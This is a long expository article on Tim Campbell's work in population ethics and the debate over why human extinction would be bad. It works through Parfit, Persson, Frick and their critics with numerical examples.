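# Tim Campbell on the ethics of human extinction

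## Parfit's argument about extinction and Campbell's place in the debate

Tim Campbell is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm who works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Human extinction presents an extreme case, a choice between an outcome in which many more people come into existence and one in which nobody does. Most people think extinction would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. They disagree mainly about whether it would be bad only because of what happens to the people alive at the time, or also because everyone who would have lived later would never exist. Campbell's published arguments bear on the premises of that dispute.

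Campbell defended a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University in October 2015, according to Campbell's staff page, *Tim Campbell*. From 2015 to 2018, Campbell was part of a research project led by the philosopher Krister Bykvist. The Institute for Futures Studies' project description, *Valuing future lives*, lists existential risk among the practical problems the work was meant to help with. Campbell also co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) and two volumes of essays on Derek Parfit's legacy, *Principles and Persons* (2021) and *Ethics and Existence* (2022).

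### Parfit's three outcomes

Most later writers start from an argument that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is larger. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much larger, but expected most people to choose the step from peace to the 99% war, which adds 99 times as many deaths.

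The reason is that most of human history may still lie ahead. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If some people survive the war, their descendants can rebuild, but if nobody survives, all of that future history is lost.

Parfit thought that two different groups should accept this conclusion. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, should accept it because extinction removes nearly all the happiness there could have been. People who care less about sums of happiness than about science, art and moral progress should accept it because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. The second argument does not assume that creating happy people is good in itself. Johann Frick, whose work Campbell has criticised at length, makes a related argument that humanity has final value,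 meaning value for its own sake.

Parfit holds a further-loss view, on which extinction is bad both because of how it comes about and because of what is lost afterwards. On the rival equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for example through violent deaths or the grief of the last generation. The two views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children and lived out a contented life. A defender of the equivalence view would find nothing to regret in the outcome, whereas Parfit would still see an enormous loss.

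Any utilitarian further-loss view requires the future to be good on balance, which Parfit did not take for granted. In the last pages of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he asked whether human history, with all its suffering, would turn out to have been worth it. His discussion is short and inconclusive, though he leaned towards yes. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that even someone confident that survival is good must know how good it is before deciding how much to give up for it. Survival could also go badly. *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's notes to a podcast interview, defines an existential risk as any threat to humanity's long-term potential, which covers both extinction and a future in which people survive in dire circumstances they can never escape.

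### The argument in numbers

Suppose that ten billion people are alive and each would lose 40 good years by dying now. Suppose also that a trillion later people would each live 70 good years if there were no war, and that the survivors of the 99% war would restore this future in full. Each good year counts as one unit of well-being.

| Step | Years lost by people now alive | Years lost with later people |
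|---|---|---|
| From peace to the 99% war | 396 billion | None |
| From the 99% war to extinction | 4 billion | 70 trillion |

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Killing the last 1% therefore loses 4 billion life-years plus 70 trillion, about 177 times the loss from the first step. Another view gives no weight to merely possible people, those who will exist in some outcomes but not others. This view excludes the 70 trillion, so killing the last 1% loses only 4 billion life-years, one ninety-ninth of the loss from the first step. Parfit expected most people to consider the first step the greater loss.

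On the total view, the ranking depends little on the example's figure of a trillion later people. The two steps are equal if there would be 5.6 billion, barely more than half the present population, and the second is larger if there would be more. The ranking depends much more on the assumption that the survivors would recover. Suppose that peace would make the long future certain, while the survivors of the 99% war would have only some chance of restoring it and would otherwise die out. Part of the 70 trillion then belongs in the first row of the table, because the 99% war itself puts the future at risk. If the survivors' chance is below about 50.3%, the first step is larger even on the total view. Parfit's ranking thus depends on a factual claim about what a few survivors could do, as well as on a claim about value.

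The example also shows that Parfit's later doubt could reverse what the total view implies about extinction. If the average future year were slightly bad, worth minus one hundredth of a good year, the later people would contribute minus 700 billion units. That would far outweigh the 4 billion life-years taken from the last survivors, so on the total view their deaths would improve the outcome.

Counting all lost years equally is a further assumption. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that doctors should save a 30-year-old over a newborn even when the newborn would gain twice as many years. In a 2019 chapter (abstract on PhilPeople), Campbell argued that anyone who accepts this must reject at least one of three more plausible claims. His argument gives some support to counting a child's lost years in full. But it affects only the left-hand column of losses, and on the total view these are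 all far smaller than those in the right-hand column.

On an average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, so whether killing the survivors makes the outcome worse depends partly on how well later people would live. Suppose everyone now alive has already had 30 good years, and the average covers present and later people. After the 99% war and a full recovery, the average life contains 69.6 good years. After extinction it contains 30, so killing the survivors makes the outcome much worse. If later people would instead have only 20 good years each, the average after the 99% war falls to 20.1, while the average after extinction is still 30. Killing the survivors then improves the outcome, even though every life it prevents would have been good. Including the dead in the average would change the figures again. Parfit objected to average views partly because they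 make the case for having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

### For whom would extinction be worse?

A natural defence of leaving out merely possible people appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse, or bad, for someone. Extinction is clearly bad for the people it kills. It is harder to say for whom the missing trillion lives are a loss, since the people who would have lived them never exist.

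Two of Campbell's fellow editors discussed this in an interview about the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns said that someone might accept extinction as permissible if they believed that leaving people out of existence is not wrong and does not harm them, and that human lives in general have no impersonal value. Impersonal value makes an outcome better without making it better for any particular person. "Who is it harming?" Finneron-Burns asked, and Gustaf Arrhenius called the view rather controversial. Finneron-Burns was describing this view, not defending it, and the published interview contains no answers from Campbell.

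Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something on Finneron-Burns's list. They could say that a good life benefits the person who has it even though that person would not otherwise have been worse off, which philosophers call a non-comparative benefit. They could also accept impersonal value, and there is a separate reason to do so. Arrhenius gave the standard example. Suppose we carelessly waste resources, so that future people have lives barely worth living when they could have been fantastic. We seem to have done something very wrong. Yet our choices affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people in the bad future are different people from those in the good one. They cannot complain that we made them worse off, because without our carelessness they would never have existed. This is called the non-identity problem. If the bad future is still worse, it must be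 worse in some way other than being worse for someone.

That conclusion does not establish Parfit's claim about extinction. Arrhenius's two futures contain the same number of people, so someone could rank them by quality of life and still deny that an empty future is worse than either. To get from that conclusion to Parfit's claim, one must also hold that additional good lives make the world better.

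Many people doubt this last claim. Their view, known as the intuition of neutrality, is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. John Broome, the philosopher and economist who named the intuition, showed that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good" here. Suppose we could add a person with a good life or add the same person with an even better one. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two results would be equally good. But the second result is better, because it is better for that person and worse for nobody. The phrase must instead mean that the world with the extra person and the world without are not precisely comparable.

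The looser reading has an odd consequence, which Broome also noticed. When a plainly bad change is combined with a neutral one, the result may no longer be comparable with what it replaces. In the worked example, killing the last survivors loses 4 billion life-years, which is bad, and also removes a trillion neutral lives. A defender of neutrality may then be unable to say even that extinction is worse than the 99% war. The equivalence view needs that claim, since on that view the survivors' deaths surely make things worse.

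Katie Steele argued in a research seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies that neutrality can also have demanding implications for people alive now, because we must still consider predictions about who will exist later when deciding what to do for them. She concluded that critics of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, would do better to attack its factual assumptions than its intuitive appeal.

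According to a related idea, the procreation asymmetry, we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones, other things being equal. Campbell's papers discuss both this version and a weaker one about permissibility, on which it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. Some philosophers have tried to support the weaker version with choice-dependent theories, on which whether an act is permissible can depend on whether the agent performs it. Campbell has criticised these theories too.

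Some future lives will almost certainly be miserable. If one in a hundred of the trillion were, the stronger version of the asymmetry would imply that we have reason to prevent those ten billion lives, and that the 990 billion happy ones give us no opposing reason. Taken alone, the asymmetry would then favour letting humanity end. A defender who finds this unacceptable must give some other reason for survival, such as the interests of people now alive or the value of humanity itself.

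### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit also raised the main objection to the total view, which may look like the safer choice given the trouble that the asymmetry and neutrality lead to. On the total view, a large enough population of people with "lives that are barely worth living" would be better than a population of ten billion or more people who all have excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It follows from adding up well-being. The trillion later people in the example, with 70 good years each, have 70 trillion units of well-being in total. Suppose there were instead 71 trillion people whose pains so nearly cancelled out their pleasures that each life was worth a single good year. Their total would be 71 trillion units, so the total view ranks this second future higher.

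A theory can escape this objection and still support Parfit's argument about extinction, because the Repugnant Conclusion compares one large population with another, whereas Parfit's argument compares a large population with none. A critical-level theory, for example, counts a life as improving the world only if its well-being exceeds some fixed level above zero. If that level is ten good years, each later person in the example still adds 60 units, so extinction still loses 60 trillion, while each of the 71 trillion barely good lives now subtracts nine. The theory therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has another troubling implication, which Arrhenius has pointed out: adding a few people in torment can be better than adding a great many people whose lives are good but fall below the level. The verdict on extinction also depends on where the level is set. If it is above 70, the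 theory implies that it would be better if none of the later people in the example ever lived.

In 2021 Campbell joined a large group of philosophers and economists in signing *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement in the journal *Utilitas*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the signatories believe that the Repugnant Conclusion inspired the pioneering stage of research in population ethics but "now receives too much focus", and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal.

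This is advice about research priorities. Someone can sign it and still think that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to the total view or to any claim about extinction. But it does weaken a common shortcut, in which a philosopher notes that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion and so rejects the total view, along with whatever it implies about human survival. The "Valuing future lives" team had already listed the assumption behind this shortcut as one to examine. The Institute for Futures Studies described it as the assumption that a theory must be rejected if it fails even one condition, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

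### Campbell on extinction itself

Campbell does not appear to have published a talk, working paper or interview on whether human extinction would in itself be bad. The most likely place for one was the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a programme at the Institute for Futures Studies that ran from 2023 to 2025 and of which Campbell was a member. Its topics included social collapse, planning under great uncertainty, and personal identity and emulated minds. The centre issued a working paper on extinction risk, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), but Campbell did not co-write it. The paper concerns the hypothesis that civilisation is passing through a period of unusually high risk.

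Campbell comes closest to a direct statement in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025), a survey article he wrote with five colleagues, most of them from the same centre. The phrase is from Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the coming centuries. MacAskill (2020) quotes the passage at length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Campbell and his colleagues examined six existing definitions of such a hinge, proposed a seventh, and found that none met all their criteria. On extinction, they conclude only that current existential risks warrant urgent attention, and that strong action against them does not require showing that the present is the most critical moment in history. Parfit could accept this conclusion, and so could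 a defender of the equivalence view, for whom the deaths of ten billion people would be reason enough for urgency.

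## Whether people who never exist can lose anything, 2017 to 2021

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction is wrong only because of its effects on people who already exist. She considered four possible reasons: billions of people would never come into existence, rational life and civilisation would end, people alive at the time would suffer pain or early death, and they might also suffer psychological trauma, for instance from knowing that nobody would come after them.

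She judged these reasons by the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which tests whether an act is wrong by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw two restrictions from this theory. Impersonal values give nobody grounds for rejecting a principle, and only the reasons of individuals count. The first restriction excludes the end of civilisation as a loss in itself, and the second excludes the billions of people who would never exist. If humanity ends, no individual has missed out on existence, so nobody can object on that ground. People can still object to pain, early death and trauma, because these happen to people who exist.

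This claim is about which acts are wrong, while the equivalence view is about which outcomes are bad, but someone could easily hold both. If Finneron-Burns is right, no one would have grounds for complaint in the earlier case of a contented last generation.

### The puzzle about Adam

The argument draws on an older puzzle about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Suppose that a possible child, Adam, would have a life worth +5 to him, where anything above zero is good. If this life would be better for Adam than never existing, then never existing would be worse for him. But if Adam never existed, there would be no Adam for it to be worse for. So existing cannot be better for him than never existing. John Broome has argued this way. If this reasoning works, it also applies to each of the trillion later people in the earlier example illustrating Parfit's comparison,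 and extinction is not worse for any of them.

Gustaf Arrhenius and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz resist the middle step. In their view, existence can be better for Adam than non-existence, but this comparison holds only if Adam exists, so it implies nothing about an Adam who was never born. It therefore does not identify anyone who loses by extinction, because the later people would never exist.

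### Persson's merely possible persons

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson argues in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017) that people who never exist do lose something. In his view, someone who never exists is still a merely possible person, for whom never existing is worse than a good life would have been. He derives this from two premises he calls incontestable: that nothing is good or bad for someone who never exists, and that having nothing good or bad is worse for a being than having a life that is good overall. If Persson is right, extinction in the example has a trillion victims besides the people it kills.

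Campbell reviewed the book in the year it appeared and returned to it in 2020 with Krister Bykvist in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. They point out that the second premise compares two facts that cannot both hold. If nothing is good for Adam, then it is not a fact that things are good for him overall. They then repair the argument on Persson's behalf by comparing two states of affairs instead, Adam's not existing and his existing with a good life. The repaired argument is valid, but they think both premises are open to serious doubt.

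Bykvist and Campbell's most important objection is to Persson's claim that non-existence is neutral for a person because it is neither good nor bad for them. Something can also be neither good nor bad for a person because it has no value for them at all. One thing can be better for Adam than another only if both have some value for him, just as one thing can be hotter than another only if both have a temperature. Water at zero degrees is colder than water at five degrees, but the number seven is not colder than either because it has no temperature. Persson therefore needs non-existence to have neutral value, as the water has a temperature of zero. He could instead deny that things must have value for someone before they can be better or worse for that person, but Bykvist and Campbell find no argument in his book for treating value so differently from temperature.

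They also doubt that there are any merely possible persons. The pope could have two children, but it does not follow that there are already, in some sense, two possible children of the pope. Persson's inference would be valid given the Barcan formula, a principle in the logic of possibility according to which, if there could be something of a certain kind, then there is something that could be of that kind. Philosophers dispute the principle, and Persson told Bykvist and Campbell that he had not meant to rely on it.

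Even if merely possible persons exist, it is unclear how they relate to ordinary people. Bykvist and Campbell imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition and an utterly miserable life. Persson seems committed to saying that non-existence would have been better for Tommy, because a merely possible being would have had a neutral condition instead. If that being is Tommy, something with no place in space and time could have been a flesh-and-blood child. If it is someone or something else, its condition does not show what would have been better for Tommy. In conversation, Persson seemed to accept the second option and compared merely possible beings to abstract properties that concrete people make actual.

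The first option has defenders, including Timothy Williamson, whose book on modal logic Bykvist and Campbell cite. He holds that some things that are not concrete could have been concrete. But a follower of Persson who took this option would still have to explain how anything could be better or worse for a being with no mind or body. Persson offers an analogy with an infant born without the capacity for consciousness. He thinks nothing is good or bad for the infant, yet its condition is worse for it than a good conscious life. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the infant is at least a living animal. They add that the infant might not be the one who benefits from a working brain. If people essentially have a capacity for consciousness, then giving the infant a working brain would bring a new person into existence, whom they call Beth, and she would be the one with the good life.

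In *Reply to Bykvist and Campbell on Possible Beings*, Persson (2021) thanked them for prompting him to clarify his position and restated in a note his belief that no theory of our identity is correct. If he is right, the point about Beth loses its support because it depends on such a theory, but the objection about temperature is unaffected.

### Good for Adam without being better for him

On Bykvist and Campbell's own proposal, a life at +5 would be good for Adam, and that can be a reason to create him, even though it would not be better for him than never existing. His life would be a non-comparative benefit, and Tommy's would be a non-comparative harm.

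| View | Value of the life for Adam | Value of never existing for Adam | If extinction prevents the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persson's merely possible persons | +5 | 0 | A merely possible Adam is worse off by 5 |
| Non-comparative benefit | +5 | None, not even 0 | Nobody is worse off, but there was a reason to let Adam exist |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | +5 | None | Nobody is worse off, and nobody can object |

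If a trillion people like Adam never exist, Persson's view implies that these merely possible people lose 5 trillion units in total. On the non-comparative view, nobody loses these units, but there are a trillion reasons to let humanity continue. This application to extinction goes beyond what Bykvist and Campbell wrote. They give no rule for adding such reasons or weighing them against the interests of people already alive. The Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021) lists their article under climate justice, as work on the non-identity problem.

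The proposal conflicts with the stronger version of the procreation asymmetry, which favoured letting humanity end when one in a hundred of the trillion lives would be miserable. Suppose the miserable lives would each be at −5 and the rest at +5. If non-comparative benefits and harms both count and can be added together, survival has a net benefit of 4.9 trillion units.

Persson had already objected to reasons of this kind. Suppose you can either create A, who would have a good life, or benefit B, who exists anyway. If you don't create A, there is no A whom you have harmed, so the reason to create A no longer exists and you have not acted against it. Bykvist and Campbell reply that this objection works only against moral actualists, who hold that a reason to benefit someone depends on that person's actually existing at some time. On a different view they describe, the reason to act is that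 somebody would live a good life if you did, which is true even if you never act. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024) raises another problem for actualism, describing a case in which a utilitarian theory that counts only actual people's interests prescribes choices that are worse for every one of those people than the opposite choices.

Persson's other objection is that a benefit may prevent the same person from having a greater one, in which case we have no reason to give it. Bykvist and Campbell agree that we have no reason to give someone a small pleasure rather than a large one. But they reply that we can still have a reason to give the small pleasure rather than none, and Adam would have none if he never existed.

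### Whether the uncreated could object

On this account, the reason to create Adam does not depend on anyone having a complaint, but contractualism traces wrongness to objections that individuals could make. S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, both then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argued that contractualists can find such objections among future people. They drew on a posthumous 2017 paper by Parfit and credited Bykvist with first proposing this kind of argument ten years earlier.

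Parfit suggested that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. A good life counts as a benefit, so by this principle extinction is in one way worse than survival even if it is worse for nobody. He also thought we could have reasons of benevolence to do what would be good for a possible person. In 2011 he had written that we cannot appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist. The later paper left open whether an act can be wrong when it wrongs nobody, a question Parfit promised to return to but never did.

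Beard and Kaczmarek go further, arguing that when we choose between extinction and survival, we should consider Adam as he is in the outcome where he exists and is glad of it. His interests there count against any principle that would have prevented his life. They think Finneron-Burns is wrong to count only burdens, because failing to receive a benefit can also give someone grounds to object. She had also argued that existence cannot be in anyone's interest because it is a precondition for having interests. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a person's interest is in the kind of life they would have. Otherwise, they argue, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with creating someone whose life would be terrible.

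It is doubtful that this gives Adam a complaint. He has nothing to complain about if humanity survives, since he then has his life at +5, and he never exists if humanity ends. To have a complaint, he would have to both exist and have missed out on existing, which is impossible. Tommy's case is different because he exists in the outcome in which we wrong him. Beard and Kaczmarek say that failing to create people like Adam would be bad for them and a kind of harm. But if non-existence has no value for Adam, as Bykvist and Campbell maintain, then it has no negative value for him either.

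Beard and Kaczmarek could stop appealing to harm and rely only on the reasons Adam would have if he lived. Contractualists would then have to justify a choice to people whom that choice prevents from existing. Scanlon's theory could be extended in this way, but the arguments so far don't require it. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves accept that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to agree, and they consider it legitimate to deny that potential people have claims.

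Finneron-Burns also warned that if possible people could object to not existing, almost everything would be wrong, since even everyday activities prevent some people from coming into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist may be weaker than an existing person's claim to be made better off. Such a discount could change Parfit's ranking. If each later person's year counts for one thousandth of a year lost by someone now alive, the 70 trillion lost years in the earlier example count as 70 billion. Killing the last survivors then loses 74 billion years in all, mostly those of later people, compared with 396 billion in the 99% war. Killing the last survivors is the larger loss only if a later person's year counts for more than about 1/179 of a year lost by someone now alive.

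Contractualists like Scanlon compare individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so they cannot use these sums. Accepting that future people have claims would give them a further reason against extinction, but a trillion people sharing that reason would not make it a trillion times stronger.

Beard and Kaczmarek also argue against Johann Frick, who defends the intuition of neutrality partly by claiming that we already live by it. When we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people saved and ignore their descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we ignore miserable descendants as well as happy ones, which neutrality does not justify. They suggest that we leave descendants out because we know too little about their lives. When we know more, as with genetic screening to spare future people from disability, we count the effects. This makes road safety poor evidence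 for neutrality. But screening is not strong evidence against it, since someone can care how well future people live while being neutral about whether there are any.

### Persons and experiences

The dispute so far assumes that it matters who lives a good life. In *Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics*, Campbell (2021) discusses a claim by Parfit that puts this assumption in doubt. Parfit claimed that if reductionism about persons is true, it is more plausible for ethics to focus on experiences than on the persons who have them. He accepted reductionism. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, reductionists hold that a person's existence and identity over time just consist in more particular facts about physical and mental events and the relations between them, and that these facts do not presuppose that any person exists. Parfit compared persons with nations, which exist but are nothing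 over and above their citizens, their territory and what the citizens do together.

Part of the connection concerns the boundaries between lives. *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many people think it acceptable to maximise the good within a single life but wrong to maximise it across lives. I can accept pain today for my own greater benefit next year, but that does not entitle me to impose the pain on you for someone else's benefit. If the unity of a life consists only in relations between events, this contrast may deserve less weight. Parfit concluded that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal, and Adams took up the question in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a critical notice of Parfit's book. A reductionist could accept this account of persons and still resist the conclusion. A friendship may consist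 only in feelings, conversations and time spent together, yet it can matter in its own right, and the same could be true of a person.

If Parfit's inference is sound, the equivalence view is harder to defend. In the earlier example, killing the last 100 million survivors takes 4 billion good years from them, the same number that about 57 million later people would live in total. On the equivalence view, only the survivors' years count as a loss, because only the survivors already exist. A theory concerned with experiences, and not with who has them, has no obvious basis for that distinction. Such a theory could count neither set of years, but then a victim's lost years would not help to explain why a painless killing is bad.

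Impersonal accounts of extinction do not depend on the inference being sound. When reductionists call a fact impersonal, they mean that we can describe it without mentioning persons. This is separate from impersonal value, which someone could believe in while thinking that persons are irreducible. Arrhenius's case of wasted resources supports impersonal value whatever persons turn out to be. A focus on experiences would also not be enough to establish the further-loss view, because someone could hold that any experiences there are should be good without holding that it is better for there to be more of them.

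## Frick on the survival of humanity and Campbell's reply, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 Johann Frick of Princeton University presented his paper "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" at a workshop in Stockholm, and Campbell commented on it. Stockholm University's online programme lists Campbell and Finneron-Burns as contacts for the workshop. Finneron-Burns spoke there on extinction the next day. Frick's paper grew out of his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), whose committee included Parfit. The dissertation defended the procreation asymmetry and argued that it is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival.

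### The argument from additional lives

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, examines what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, an additional happy life makes the world better.
2. So, other things being equal, the world is better the more happy lives people ever live.
3. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be.
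4. So, other things being equal, the world is better if humanity survives longer, which gives us a moral reason to ensure that it does.

A happy life here means any life worth living. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes side effects, such as the suffering that a longer human future might cause to animals.

Frick rejects the first premise. He holds that well-being has conditional value. It matters that people fare well if they exist, but this gives us no reason to want more people. The condition is that people exist, whoever they are. A future with two people at well-being levels 5 and 3 is therefore worse than one with the same first person at 5 and a different second person at 5. Frick can therefore agree with Arrhenius that wasting resources makes the future worse, even when it changes who will live.

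He needs to hold only that adding happy lives is neutral across a wide range of well-being levels, not that additional happy lives never matter. He allows that the existence of van Gogh or Kafka may have made the world better because of their art, which is close to Parfit's second argument about the highest human achievements.

### Broome's greediness objection

John Broome's main objection to neutrality is its "greediness", his term for the way a neutral change can cancel out a bad one. Three small populations illustrate the argument.

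| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If adding a person at level 1 is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it contains more well-being, distributed more equally. So C is not worse than A either, because if it were, B would be worse than A too. Yet moving from A to C makes the second person worse off and otherwise only adds someone whose existence is supposedly neutral. Broome thinks a bad change and a neutral one should together be bad.

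Frick responds by accepting the greediness. He understands neutrality as parity, a relation that the philosopher Ruth Chang proposed for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers as a surgeon and as a violinist might be on a par. If so, a slightly lower salary for the violinist need not make that career worse than the surgeon's. Two populations of different sizes could also be on a par, in which case a small loss to existing people need not make the larger population worse.

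The career example makes small losses easy to accept, but the same reasoning permits large ones. If the second and third people in B trade places, the levels become 5, 1 and 5. If it doesn't matter who has which level, this outcome is as good as B and so no worse than A, even though the second person has lost four fifths of their well-being. Frick leaves open exactly when a larger population is better or worse than a smaller one, so his account sets no limit on how much harm additional people can offset.

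Broome rejects neutrality but does not accept the Argument from Additional Lives. According to a note in *On the survival of humanity*, he believes there is a single level of well-being above which an extra life makes the world better, but he does not know where that level lies. He leans towards thinking that extinction would be bad, but says that philosophers have more work to do before they can be sure.

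Greediness can also help defenders of the asymmetry. The earlier case with one miserable life in every hundred seemed to show that the asymmetry favours letting humanity end. In *Do not go gentle*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Andreas Mogensen argues that this inference misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. If neutrality is greedy, 990 billion happy lives could absorb the badness of ten billion miserable ones, so survival would not be worse than extinction. It would not be better either, so greediness gives no positive reason to keep humanity going.

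### Humanity's final value

Frick finds that positive reason in humanity itself, which he thinks has final value, as wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures do. We should respond to some kinds of value by producing more of what has them, and to others by respecting and protecting what already has them. Someone who properly values a language wants it to survive, but need not want there to be more languages. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that valuing something does not always involve wanting it to last. We savour a concert, for example, without wishing it would go on for ever. Frick thinks humanity is one of the things that can last and that we should cherish.

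This reason applies even to the contented last generation, because something of final value ends with them. Frick's account is therefore a further-loss view that does not rely on the claim that happy lives are worth adding. But Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and says that miserable future lives would presumably outweigh or cancel this reason.

Frick takes no position on how strong the reason is. In the worked example from Parfit's argument, the first step, the 99% war, deprives people now alive of 392 billion more good years than the second step, killing the last survivors. If the lives of later people are left out, the second step is the greater loss only if humanity's final value is worth more than those 392 billion years. Someone could therefore accept everything Frick says about final value and still think the first step is far worse.

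### Promises and possible children

Three years later, Frick (2020) set out the full theory behind his rejection of the first premise in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He argues that earlier defences of the asymmetry failed because they assumed that well-being is something to promote. According to *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, philosophers widely regard Frick's paper as the best existing defence of the asymmetry.

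Frick compares having children with making promises. You have reason to keep a promise you have made, and reason not to make one you know you would break. But you have no reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept ones. Frick thinks we have reason to avoid falling short of the standard that applies to promises once we make them, but no reason to create occasions for meeting it. He thinks a similar standard applies to creating people.

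His Threshold Requirement expresses this as a conditional reason: you have reason to ensure that, if you create a new person, that person's life is worth living. Philosophers call such a reason "wide-scope" because it applies to the whole if-then statement. You can comply with it by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. Two rules then turn the conditional reason into reasons for particular acts:

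- **Rule 1.** You have reason to ensure that if you do P, you do Q. You cannot avoid doing P. So you have reason to do Q.
- **Rule 2.** You have reason to ensure that if you do P, you do Q. You cannot do Q. So you have reason not to do P.

Suppose first that any child you could have would be like Tommy, with a miserable life at −5. You cannot make such a child's life worth living, so Rule 2 gives you a reason not to create one, and you have this reason whether or not you have the child.

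Now suppose you could instead have Adam, at +5. Before he exists, Rule 1 does not apply because you can still avoid creating him, and Rule 2 does not apply because you can give him a good life. So neither rule gives you a reason to create him or not to. Once he is born, his existence is unavoidable, and Rule 1 gives you a reason to make his life worth living. Frick thinks this captures both halves of the asymmetry.

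Jonas Aaron is among the philosophers who have challenged the comparison with promising. In *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (2022), Aaron considers it alongside the claim that we have no reason to procreate merely to increase the amount of justice in the world. The comparison is weak in at least one respect, because a promise you make only in order to keep it may do nobody any good, whereas Adam's life would be good for Adam.

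### Bykvist and Campbell's objections

Campbell and Krister Bykvist circulated their criticism of Frick in 2021 and published it in 2025 as *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. They concede that Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones, and accept that the Threshold Requirement and Rule 2 together yield a reason not to create a miserable child. They mainly object that Frick never explains why there is no corresponding reason to create a happy child.

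Frick's explanation begins with what he calls bearer-regarding reasons, which concern a particular person rather than the value of a state of affairs. He says our reasons to give people well-being are of this kind, so they depend on those people existing. If Adam never exists, there is nobody for whose sake you had reason to create him.

The problem is that if you rightly decide not to create Tommy, he never exists either, yet you had a reason not to create him. Frick accepts this, and says that you can have a reason regarding Tommy even in a world without him. Bykvist and Campbell reply that a reason therefore cannot depend on the person's existence just because it is bearer-regarding. They argue that Frick has merely reaffirmed the asymmetry unless he can explain why the reason about Adam depends on Adam's existence and the reason about Tommy does not depend on Tommy's.

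Frick could avoid the mismatch by making both reasons depend on the child's existence, but this would commit him to actualism, which he rejects. Under actualism, you would have a reason not to create Tommy only if you were going to create him, so it would be hard to use that reason to decide what to do.

The gap also affects the comparison with promising. That comparison relies on the idea that we can have reason not to fail a standard but no reason to create occasions for meeting it, which is itself asymmetrical. Frick acknowledges that using this idea to explain the procreation asymmetry would beg the question without an independent argument that happy lives give no reason for creating them. The argument from bearer-regarding reasons was supposed to be that independent argument.

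Bykvist and Campbell find a separate gap in the two rules, which leave open whether you have a reason to create Adam. Similarly, if a list of reasons to visit Paris omits the food, it does not follow that the food is no reason to go. Frick could close this gap by adding that the Threshold Requirement is the only reason concerning well-being that bears on procreation. But he relies on other such reasons elsewhere, for example to explain why you should give a child a very happy life rather than a moderately happy one.

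Other problems are easier to repair. If a child's life would be exactly neutral, at 0, you cannot make it worth living, so Rule 2 gives you a reason not to create the child. Bykvist and Campbell doubt that there is such a reason, and suggest changing the rule to require only that the life be at least neutral.

They also point out that you comply with the Threshold Requirement whether you create Adam or nobody. Since the requirement has to be strong enough to rule out creating Tommy, you would have a strong reason for either choice. But defenders of the asymmetry usually think you have no positive reason to create Adam. Bykvist and Campbell suggest treating the requirement as a contrastive reason, a reason to do one thing rather than another. Since you cannot create Adam without giving him a good life, there would be nothing to contrast, and the requirement would not apply. This removes the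 strange result, but it still does not show that you have no reason to create him.

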